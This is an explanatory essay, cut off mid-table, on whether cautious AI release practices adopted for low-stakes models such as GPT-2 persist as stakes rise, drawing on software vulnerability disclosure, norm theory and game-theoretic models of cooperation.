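# Can low-stakes AI releases set lasting norms for high-stakes ones?

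## What does it mean for a release norm to last?

When an AI developer finishes training a model, someone has to decide who may use it, in what form and how soon. Developers have built up shared practices for that decision, such as testing a model before anyone outside sees it, or releasing a weak version before a strong one. Several of these practices began with models that could do little damage, and some people defended them as rehearsal for models that could do a great deal, as OpenAI did when it held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. It is an open question whether developers who are cautious with a harmless model will still be cautious with a dangerous one that is worth billions.

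Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, reasoned that if far more harmful systems are likely soon, researchers may do well to develop publication norms now, whether or not current systems need them, but that this work is worth less if such systems are a long way off. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, added that careful release of weaker systems sets a precedent for stronger ones. Both arguments assume that norms will carry over from current systems to later ones. But a practice that demands very little is easy to keep, so its survival under those conditions is weak evidence that it would last once it became harder to follow.

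### What a developer can do with a finished model

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call this "open source", but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes it from a fully open release, in which the developer also publishes the source code, the training data and all the documentation. Either way, the developer gives up most of its control, because users can remove the content filters and nobody can recall the copies.

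Restricted access means that selected or supervised users run the model without receiving its weights. The model stays on servers the developer controls, and users reach it through a website or an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. The developer can watch for misuse, limit the number of requests and cut a user off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the term "structured access" to the researcher Toby Shevlane. Some developers have tried a middle option, giving the weights only to approved researchers. Solaiman considers this restriction technically unreliable because researchers share things with one another, though it still creates some obstacle.

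At the closed end, the developer keeps the model internal. It may announce the model but give outsiders no access, as Google did with its image generator Imagen, or it may keep the model's existence secret, even from most of its own staff.

Staged release falls between these positions. The developer releases weaker versions first and stronger ones after observing the effects. Staged releases do not always go as planned. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide any release into content, timing and distribution, which is useful because a norm may govern one of these and leave the other two to the developer.

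### A software flaw from discovery to attack

People who find flaws in software face a similar decision, about information instead of models. An invented case shows the order of events.

On 5 January 2026, an independent researcher notices that a malformed file crashes WardList, a program that hospitals use to assign beds. By evening she can make such a file run commands of her choosing on the hospital's computer. She has found a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. On 7 January she writes privately to the vendor, the company that makes the program and can fix it. She sets a disclosure deadline of 7 April, when she will publish the details whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. She has allowed 90 days, the current figure in Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the published rule of Google's vulnerability research team. Until she or the vendor makes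 the flaw public, they are under an embargo, an agreement among those who know about the flaw to keep it secret.

The vendor replies on 9 January, about as quickly as *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that guide with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The vendor's engineers reproduce the crash, judge it serious, write a software patch to fix it and send the patch to the researcher to check. On 2 March, day 54, they release it to hospitals with a short public notice and an identifier from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. If the vendor runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, the researcher collects a fee. On 7 April she publishes the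 technical details.

Attackers can exploit the flaw before April. On 5 March a criminal gang compares the old and new versions of WardList, works out what the update fixed and breaks into a hospital that has not installed it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the delay between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap". If the gang had found the flaw independently in February, which is called rediscovery, the embargo would have kept hospitals unaware of a hole that criminals were already using. CISA and its partners give this as a reason to doubt that long embargoes reduce risk, and they add that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. In open-source projects, an attentive attacker may also be able to read a fix before users receive it. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes how Firefox developers kept a bug report private but put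 the fix into a public code repository before users received the update.

As in the invented example, the fix usually comes before disclosure. Among the 312 real vulnerabilities in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the fix came first in 268 cases (86%) and disclosure came first in only 19.

The WardList researcher practised coordinated disclosure, which many people still call responsible disclosure: she told the vendor first and published later. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes this as today's de facto practice. She could instead have chosen full disclosure and posted everything on 5 January, whether or not a patch existed. Hospitals would have learned of the danger immediately, but so would the gang. She could also have left publication to the vendor's discretion, as most bug bounty programmes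 still require, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). That would have let the vendor keep the flaw secret by ignoring her report, which a publication deadline prevents.

### Habit, norm, institution, law

If the researcher always writes to vendors first because she thinks it polite, and nobody would mind if she stopped, her practice is a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives tooth brushing as the standard example, since people do it whether or not they expect others to.

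A norm is a practice that members of a group follow, expect of one another and criticise others for breaking. The criticism separates a norm from a habit. Waluchow's *Lessons from Hart* explains that, for the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a social rule exists only where people share a pattern of behaviour and are critical of departures from it, including their own. So if other researchers would condemn her for posting the WardList flaw on day one, and she would feel she owed them an explanation, the practice is a norm.

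Explanations are also the best evidence an outsider has that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point to the American government's efforts to explain why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against the mines, it would have had nothing to explain. They therefore judge whether a norm exists separately from whether people obey it. If an AI developer skips a customary safety test and hurries to justify the omission, the testing norm still exists, even though the developer broke it. The norm has probably died out if a developer skips the test and nobody asks why.

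"Formal institution" is a looser term. *Formal and informal institutions* notes that scholars have used it for written rules, for rules that someone designed, and for laws. For release practices, it makes sense to apply it to written rules that a standing body administers, such as the CVE catalogue with its operational rules and numbering authorities. A law is a rule that the state enforces. Some organizations are now legally required to invite outsiders to report flaws. A US directive obliges federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act obliges software suppliers to have them. Nobody can amend a norm by vote, as a legislature can amend a law, so a group that starts with a bad norm may be stuck with it for a while.

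Lock-in, in which an early practice persists because it has become hard to abandon, can look like a norm from outside. A company whose security tools all refer to flaws by CVE identifier will keep using the identifiers even if nobody there cares about the catalogue or fears criticism. Such a practice may survive widespread indifference, then disappear quickly once someone offers a replacement that is easy to switch to.

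### Two ways for the stakes to rise

Stakes include both the harm a bad release or disclosure could do and what the actor could gain by breaking the norm. These need separate treatment because the potential harm is a reason to keep the norm, while the potential gain is a reason to break it.

More possible harm can strengthen a norm if whoever causes the harm bears enough of the consequences. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list these consequences as lost customers, damaged reputation, lawsuits and regulation. They follow less reliably when the harm falls on outsiders. The paper's example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as buyers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

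The relation fits in a line of algebra. Let G be what a developer gains by breaking the norm, H the harm that results, and s the share of H that the developer itself ends up paying for. A developer that cares only about profit keeps the norm while

G < s × H.

If G rises and nothing else changes, the norm weakens. If H rises, the norm gets stronger, but only up to a point, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Beyond that point, H can grow tenfold without changing s × H. The three authors warn that this limit may lead companies to give too little weight to catastrophic failures. The analysis describes a worst case in which companies care only about profit. The authors do not believe profit is the only motive, since the people who run and staff AI companies also care about what their products do, and such motives nearly always favour caution.

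With AI models, the two sides of the inequality are likely to rise together, because the same ability often makes a model both dangerous and valuable. A system ten years ahead of its rivals at attacking and defending computers, an example from the same paper, would be dangerous in the wrong hands and extremely valuable commercially. With a harmless model, G and H are both close to zero, so a developer's good conduct is little evidence of which side will grow faster.

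### Aim, procedure and terms

A practice can last in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to ask at three levels whether it has lasted.

| Level | The WardList flaw | A staged AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protect hospitals before attackers can use the flaw | Learn what harm a model does while there is still time to hold back a stronger one |
| Procedure | Tell the vendor privately, publish later | Release weaker versions first |
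| Terms | 90 days, who shares the secret, the size of any fee | Months between versions, who gets early access |

The political scientist Peter Hall drew a similar distinction for government policy in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), separating a policy's goals from its instruments and from the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve poverty among the old, the instrument might be a pension and the setting its weekly amount. In British economic policy from 1970 to 1989, he found that officials adjusted settings constantly and replaced instruments now and then, as with the new "cash limits" on public spending in 1976. They changed the goals only in the move from Keynesian to monetarist policy. He also argued that smaller changes do not automatically add up to a change of goals. Similarly, a shorter deadline or a longer list of approved users is weak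 evidence that anyone has abandoned a release norm's purpose.

When the stakes rise, a practice persists if members of the group keep its aim and its procedure on roughly the old terms. It adapts if they keep the aim but openly change the procedure or the terms because the old ones no longer serve that aim. It collapses if they drop the procedure, put nothing in its place and hear no objection from their peers. It also collapses if they give up the aim, even if they keep the procedure, as when developers still release in stages but only for the publicity.

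A norm can last despite exceptions if the people who make them treat them as exceptions. Project Zero has granted five exceptions to its disclosure rule in 12 years and records them publicly. Cases are harder to judge when a company drops a commitment and describes the change as an update. One reasonable check is whether the new version could still delay or alter a release that the company wants to make. If it could not, it no longer serves the aim of the original commitment.

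It is also hard to tell whether a developer that is careful with a dangerous model is following an old practice or is simply frightened of the model. Hall reports a common view among theorists of the state that the strongest influence on a policy is the policy before it, but he also notes the complaint that this doesn't explain why some legacies matter more than others. An early norm deserves credit for later caution only where there is some sign that the caution came from it, such as later developers citing the earlier practice or reusing its written rules.

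### Why look at software security

AI developers have been making contested release decisions only since about 2019, so there have been few chances to see what happens to an early practice once much more depends on it. Software security has a longer record. Its rules for handling flaws took shape among small groups of researchers, vendors and volunteers, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes norms as starting: in small, close-knit groups, often spreading well beyond them. Banks, hospitals and power companies later came to rely on the software these rules covered. CISA now coordinates the repair and disclosure of flaws in medical devices and in industrial control systems, the computers that operate plants and electricity grids. The potential gain from defecting also grew, since anyone who finds a flaw in such a system can use or sell it instead of reporting it.

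## Why did OpenAI treat GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous models?

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI, an AI laboratory, trained it on 8 million web pages. When researchers gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story featuring an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. It often needed several tries to produce a good passage, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Still, no earlier model had produced text that stayed coherent for so long.

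OpenAI's staff began playing with GPT-2 in 2018. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, quotes a senior member of OpenAI under the pseudonym Cameron. Cameron recalled people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. A month or two later, he was startled by the quality of fake stories he generated with it about Theresa May and Brexit. In January 2019, Google researchers listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model. Cameron expected Google to publish its work in the usual way, and OpenAI wanted to frame the discussion first.

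AI researchers expected one another to share trained models along with their papers, a norm that early leaders of the field had deliberately created, according to Crootof (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. OpenAI had to break this norm to start a new one of caution.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. The full model had 1.5 billion. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

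In February OpenAI did not promise to release the larger versions. It adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version, said it would release the two larger ones gradually, and began sharing them privately with outside researchers. It released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

Four universities and institutes studied the models in the meantime. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies. Groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on the model's biases and on detecting its output. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full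 model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model.

Outside evidence did inform the decision, as the plan intended. But a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can keep finding small differences until it has released everything. In August OpenAI had drawn the opposite lesson from Cornell's work, which found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said such results made it generally more cautious.

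By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone use it that way. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, a rate too low to rely on alone.

By then, other groups had published models of similar size, so withholding the full GPT-2 protected very little, and practice was the main reason left for the delay. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

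### The argument for rehearsing

Practice was part of the motive from the start. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI withheld the model partly because people might misuse it and partly as a symbol, to show that a lab could depart from the default. The symbolic motive rests on the premises that more dangerous models are coming, that norms take years to change, that starting early sacrifices little, and that norms adopted early will still guide people later.

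OpenAI said publicly that it expected more dangerous models. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and in February 2019 it said GPT-2 might be the beginning of those concerns. Cameron said that if laboratories did not start changing their publication norms when doing so would "seem like a big joke", they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important.

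Some evidence suggested that agreement would come slowly. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, held a dinner for researchers and corporate managers. The guests disagreed about whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing research. One manager, who had recently designed a company's review process, left keen to look into adding such a check.

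In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Stanford student Eric Zelikman argued that researchers should develop expectations and guidelines on easy cases before harder ones arrived. He called GPT-2 a "good toy example" with real implications. A laboratory that handles a weak model badly does little damage and can correct its approach. With GPT-2, however, academics lost access to a useful model, and OpenAI's reputation among them suffered, as Cameron said the laboratory had expected.

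Nobody in 2019 could show that early norms would carry over to more dangerous models. OpenAI hoped its experiment would serve as a case study and pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where people had debated responsible publication for longer. Later developers can learn from a case study how to stage a release, but it gives them no reason to do so when staging is expensive.

There are signs that GPT-2's staged release influenced how OpenAI released later models. In 2021 OpenAI also staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A policy staff member, whom Shevlane calls Robin, said the reasons were basically the same as for GPT-2. Through the staging, OpenAI learned that users could steer image generators with CLIP, a use it had not given much thought to. Robin also described the decision to offer GPT-3, the next language model, only through restricted access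 as "unfinished business from GPT-2". These examples show influence within only one company and over only two years.

### Connor Leahy's copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish his copy on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used roughly $43,000 worth of computing time donated by Google. He suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed, and he told Shevlane that the model's seeming danger had made copying it more attractive.

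Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2 called Leahy within a day. Clark described how people might use the model for disinformation campaigns like the one Russia ran on social media while annexing Crimea. Leahy took the risk more seriously after the call but still planned to publish.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris told him that publishing this model would probably do little harm, but that laboratories would someday build far more dangerous systems and would need time to make them safe. Withholding GPT-2, he argued, was a step towards norms that would give laboratories that time. Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm. He hoped for a field in which a researcher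 could say "I'm not sure how dangerous this is" and take time over it without anyone making fun of them.

Leahy had rejected an argument about GPT-2's dangers but accepted one about precedent. This is striking support for the rehearsal idea, but it comes from one person, who already admired Shlegeris's institute. He also gave up little by not releasing his copy, which turned out to be weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had published and so would have given a spammer nothing new.

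### Who waited and who published

Several organisations with working models of their own also held something back.

| Group | What it did in 2019 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, an AI company | Pledged not to release a larger model until OpenAI did | It had borrowed heavily from GPT-2 and expected OpenAI to publish soon |
| University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Kept the largest version of Grover, a fake-news generator, off the internet until September but sent it to researchers who asked | The lead author was not worried about it but did not want to annoy colleagues who were |
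| AI21 Labs, an Israeli company | Published only a version the size of OpenAI's second release | Respect for colleagues at OpenAI, although it thought they exaggerated the fake-news risk |
| NVIDIA, a chip maker | Published the code for a model of 8.3 billion parameters but not the weights | To avoid bad publicity, according to Cameron |

None of these reasons required believing that GPT-2 was dangerous. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a norm, because some groups will defer to another laboratory's caution without sharing its fears. But they deferred for only a few months, and at least one of them assumed the wait would be short.

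On 20 August OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible". More than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a model of the full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released one. By standard measures their model was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the version OpenAI had just published. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing time, mostly on later attempts that did not improve on their first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could build such a model for under $10,000.

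In September researchers at the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that lets the user choose a style, such as that of an online conspiracy-theory forum. They justified the release at length. They argued that publication helps other scientists check results and prepare defences, and that scientists cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. Before publishing, they consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, who gave them a list of questions to consider, but Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

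Finnemore and Sikkink treat an effort to justify breaking a norm as evidence that the norm exists. By that test, Salesforce's explanations suggest that a norm of caution had begun to form, though it was still much weaker than the norm of openness. Leahy described the field's default as "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and OpenAI received most of the mockery.

Google's cloud computing team gave free computing time to Leahy and the Brown students, and the Grover and Salesforce teams also thanked it for help. Gokaslan explained that large language models were good advertising for Google's own chips, which were for a while the easiest to train them on. The cloud team asked the Brown students to publish quietly. But a few months later, Google's researchers decided not to publish the weights of a chatbot of their own, citing safety and bias.

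Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could download something like the full model. He found that companies coordinated better than universities, since a company can block its researchers from publishing and employs lawyers and press officers who worry about the consequences. But the same control could also let a company push a release through if it stood to make enough money from it.

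That possibility went untested in 2019. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, and none of the groups that waited gave up a major product by doing so. In the earlier inequality, the gain from breaking the norm was close to zero, yet some people broke it anyway, with help from a company that wanted to advertise its chips. This suggests that the norm would have held up poorly if breaking it had been very profitable. But many of those who published thought GPT-2 was harmless, and they might have acted differently with a plainly harmful model. If the model had been more expensive, there would also have been fewer groups to coordinate. The episode doesn't show how these effects balance when both the danger and the profit are large.

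### Was the delay pointless?

Some critics thought withholding GPT-2 was futile because others could replicate it. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated that training an equivalent model would cost about $50,000 in rented computing time, or perhaps twice that after mistakes. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but small organisations that might help build defences could not. Howard still valued the couple of months people would have to prepare, which he compared to the warning security researchers give before publishing a flaw. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

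OpenAI had already conceded that others could reproduce its work. It argued that withholding the model would at first reduce the number who could do so and give everyone more time for discussion. The delay lasted longer than Howard expected, although nobody has shown that it prevented any harm.

The machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen thought the precedent might matter more than the delay. If so, the ease of replicating GPT-2 does less damage to OpenAI's case, since withholding the model could be useful practice even if it protected nobody. But a researcher who remembered 2019 mainly for Gokaslan and Cohen's announcement, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", might conclude that holding back a model is a waste of effort.

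### The cost to academics

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in February 2019 that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full GPT-2 model but not academics. It feared that other companies would take this as permission to publish less, in a field where a few laboratories already held most of the computing power.

EFF also rejected the comparison between withholding GPT-2 and responsible disclosure of software flaws, because no vendor could issue a patch for fake news and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that openness was the better protection because the public would learn to distrust generated text as it had learned to distrust edited photographs. If OpenAI insisted on a delay, he wanted it to commit to a release date.

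OpenAI partly answered this criticism by working with outside partners and eventually publishing everything, but it never set a date in advance. There is a case for leaving the date open, since serious research on a model's social effects can take weeks, months or sometimes years, according to Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release. But with an open-ended delay, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is still studying the model or just stalling.

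OpenAI's restrictions on access to GPT-2 helped prompt other researchers to build the copies that undermined its release schedule. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a limited demonstration of a smaller model, so the group built its own. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but failed to get access.

Giving researchers more access would probably have reduced the number of copies, but each additional recipient could have leaked the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access after publishing unflattering results.

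### Publicity and false alarms

Many researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. The company was raising money in 2019 as it moved away from non-profit status, and its briefings led to headlines about a robot apocalypse. Shevlane points out that a lab can hardly warn about a new ability without also claiming credit for it, because the same novelty makes a model both impressive and risky.

Crootof accepts that companies may invent security concerns to excuse self-interested secrecy. She responds that a laboratory can describe what its model does and give its reasons for withholding it, so that others can judge those reasons and criticise bad ones. OpenAI did some of this, although EFF dismissed its account of the risks as a list of bullet points. Cameron's interview supports the view that OpenAI's concern was sincere, but it also confirms that OpenAI wanted to make a public statement, which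 outsiders cannot easily distinguish from marketing.

Another worry was that false alarms would reduce laboratories' credibility. One AI researcher compared overstating AI's abilities or progress to running up credit card debt with the public's trust. If laboratories warn about a harmless model, people may ignore their warnings about a dangerous one, in which case the practice will have made the dangerous model harder to handle.

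This is a serious problem for the rehearsal argument, because rehearsing is low-risk only if the model is fairly harmless, and a warning about a fairly harmless model will usually look foolish later. Zelikman's advice would make the problem worse. He thought refusing to release the model at all had more emotional force than announcing a delay. That may be true, but a refusal is also more embarrassing to reverse nine months later.

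OpenAI could answer that it had said it was unsure, though few headlines conveyed that. Leahy's case suggests that a more honest approach might work, because Shlegeris persuaded him while admitting that the model was probably harmless. A laboratory that said "this is a drill" would lose less credibility if nothing happened, but fewer people might be willing to take part.

### Jack Clark's second thoughts

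Clark, by then at Anthropic, another AI developer, returned to the subject in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that sound forecasts of AI's risks will come true at some point, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and with how much damage. Clark considered this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. Willison notes that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

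Clark, writing mainly about governments, called policy a "ratchet" because governments rarely give back powers they have acquired. If he is right, the rehearsal argument's premises that early rules last and that starting early carries little risk conflict. The more likely an early rule is to last, the more harm a bad one can do, so starting early is low-risk only while people can still change their minds. A voluntary norm among laboratories is easier to abandon than a law, so it is safer to try but less likely to last.

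His remedy was to favour a few ideas that would be useful in any future over a confident bet on one future (excerpted in Burget, 2024, *GPT2, Five Years On*). He still stood by one recommendation OpenAI made with GPT-2, that governments should systematically track what AI systems can do and how they spread through society.

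## Does cooperation begun at low stakes survive when the stakes rise?

Clark's ratchet depends on state power, which AI laboratories don't have over one another. Economists and political scientists have still described ways for a voluntary practice to outlast the circumstances in which it began. Game theory offers less support for rehearsing cooperation on harmless models, because in its basic account people decide whether to cooperate based on what they can gain or lose from now on, regardless of past good behaviour.

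### Why early choices can stick

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David asked why people still typed on QWERTY keyboards, a layout from the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. Anyone who preferred another layout would have had to retrain and find an employer with the right machine.

The economist Brian Arthur worked out a more general case in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns. Suppose a newcomer values A at 6 and B at 10, plus 1 for each person already using that technology. If A happens to get five users ahead, even this newcomer picks A, which puts A further ahead for the next one.

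Some practices in security and AI, such as using CVE identifiers, are like the QWERTY keyboard layout in that they become more useful as more people adopt them. Holding back a model is different, because the more laboratories do it, the more any one of them can earn by releasing. Each laboratory that joins gives the others more reason to leave, so this kind of restraint is less likely to last.

In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the claim that lock-in kept QWERTY in use despite a better rival. Much of the evidence that August Dvorak's layout was faster came from a wartime US Navy test that Dvorak himself seems to have been involved in. A government test in 1956 found that retraining typists on his layout was not worth the cost. QWERTY may simply have been good enough. People also infer lock-in elsewhere from the fact that something has lasted, often without other evidence,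 but lock-in is supposed to explain why it lasted. A convincing case for lock-in needs to identify a better alternative and estimate the cost of switching. If developers keep publishing system cards, which report a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, they may be locked in, or the cards may just take little effort to produce.

### When people stop asking why

Finnemore and Sikkink describe how a norm can instead last because people come to take it for granted. A few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade others to adopt it. If enough do, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly, often to governments that care more about their standing than about the issue. In the last stage hardly anyone debates the norm, as with women's right to vote today.

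Finnemore and Sikkink's example of a tipping point is the campaign against land mines. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of all states, supported a ban, and that December more than 120 signed the treaty. Who joins also matters, so a norm of cautious release needs the laboratories with the strongest models, just as a ban on mines needs the states that make them.

Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many norms never reach the tipping point. The GPT-2 norm probably didn't, because some groups published before the practice could spread. Followers who join for their reputation are useful early on, but their reasons for joining are also the easiest to outweigh. A norm that people no longer question should be sturdier, at least until the possible profit is large enough that someone questions it again.

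### The sum a developer faces

Suppose two AI developers release new models in repeated rounds. In each round, a developer can test its model properly or rush it out. If both test, each earns 3 (which game theorists call R, for reward). If both rush, each earns 1 (P, for punishment). If only one rushes, it earns 5 (T, for temptation) and the other earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because in a single round each developer earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both test than if both rush.

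Repetition can change the result. Suppose each developer tests for as long as the other does, and rushes for ever once the other has rushed. Let s₀ be the stake today and sₜ the stake t rounds from now, each multiplying all the payoffs in its round. (The s in the earlier formula, the developer's share of the harm, is a different quantity.) Let δ be the value of a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff today, allowing for both impatience and the chance that the contest ends. A self-interested developer keeps testing while

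s₀(T − R) ≤ Σ δᵗ · sₜ(R − P), summed over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The left side is the extra profit from rushing today, and the right side is everything the developer later loses because the other has stopped cooperating. With δ at 0.9, the weights on future rounds are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 9. T − R and R − P are both 2, so if later stakes all equal s, the condition becomes s₀ ≤ 9s, which means cooperation survives a single round with stakes up to nine times those of later rounds.

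| Stakes | Gain from rushing now | Later loss | Does testing survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 2 | 18 | Yes |
| 1,000 in every round | 2,000 | 18,000 | Yes |
| 1 now, growing 5% a round | 2 | About 34 | Yes, more easily |
| 1 now, halving every round | 2 | About 1.6 | No |
| 10 now, 1 in every later round | 20 | 18 | No |
| 1 now, nothing afterwards | 2 | 0 | No |

Cooperation is harder to sustain when today's stakes are high compared with tomorrow's. A uniform rise in stakes does no damage by itself, since multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies both the gain from defecting now and the value of future cooperation. Developers who expect a long series of ever more valuable models therefore have more reason to cooperate than they had in 2019, while those who expect one particular model to be worth far more than any later one have less.

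A decisive last round undermines cooperation more than the table suggests. If both developers know when it will come, both will rush in that round whatever has happened before. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then brings no later reward, so both will rush in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end date is less harmful because it only lowers δ. But a low δ makes cooperation fragile. At δ = 0.5, the weights on later rounds add up to 1, and a developer will rush in any round worth more than the ones that follow.

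Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner applied this reasoning to price-fixing in 1986. Members of a cartel gain most from undercutting one another when demand is unusually high, but the punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal. In their model, the cartel survives a boom by lowering its agreed price, which leaves members less to gain by cheating. They cited price wars in good times, including one among American car makers in 1955. Laboratories might similarly preserve a testing agreement through a very profitable period by shortening the tests, though the shorter tests might no longer catch anything.

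Their booms are temporary. In 1991 John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington studied demand that rises and falls in cycles and found that firms have more trouble colluding while demand is falling, when they have less future business to protect. This finding fits the third and fourth rows of the table.

Even when the inequality holds, the developers may not cooperate. If each expects the other to rush, each does best by rushing, however patient they both are. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* notes that theorists cannot say definitively which outcome people will reach, and that subjects in earlier experiments often failed to settle on one. An early practice therefore has some room to matter where both outcomes are possible, because it gives everyone a reason to expect cooperation. It cannot make a self-interested developer give up a gain larger than its future loss.

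### Starting small on purpose

Someone who doesn't know whether a partner is trustworthy can begin with something unimportant. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other, set the stakes of their relationship together and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, starting small helps because a partner with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are low. Its example is arms reduction, which countries usually negotiate in phases because a country that disarmed all at once would suffer badly if the other cheated. In a related model, *Starting Small and Commitment*, it quickly becomes clear which partners are good and which are bad, and two good ones can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first.

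But the stakes must not rise too fast. Suppose a partner can profit only by cheating, and can cheat only once. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a stake of 111 next round is worth about as much to him as 100 today. He therefore cheats now and exposes himself if the stakes grow by less than about 11% a round, but does better to cooperate and wait if they grow faster. The same growth that helps two patient partners cooperate can also hide a cheat. Similarly, a laboratory's care with a harmless model is weak evidence of its intentions if it expects the next model to be worth ten times as much.

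A small start can also test competence. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a poorer country to find out whether it can handle a large project. A staged release could similarly show whether a laboratory is good at spotting misuse. That knowledge remains useful when profits rise, even if the laboratory is no longer willing to use it.

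### Experiments on trust without temptation

In July 2010, economists at Renmin University of China in Beijing tested whether groups cooperate better if the stakes rise slowly. They recruited 256 people, mostly students, and put them in groups of four. In each period, every player received 20 points and chose whether to give a fixed stake to a common pool. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone did not give, those who had given lost their stake. Players could not talk, did not know the future stakes, and learned only whether all four had given.

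The highest stake was 14 points in 16 of the 18 sessions and 12 points in the other two. The three main versions of the game differed only in the first six periods.

| Stakes | Groups succeeding in period 7 | Groups succeeding in period 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
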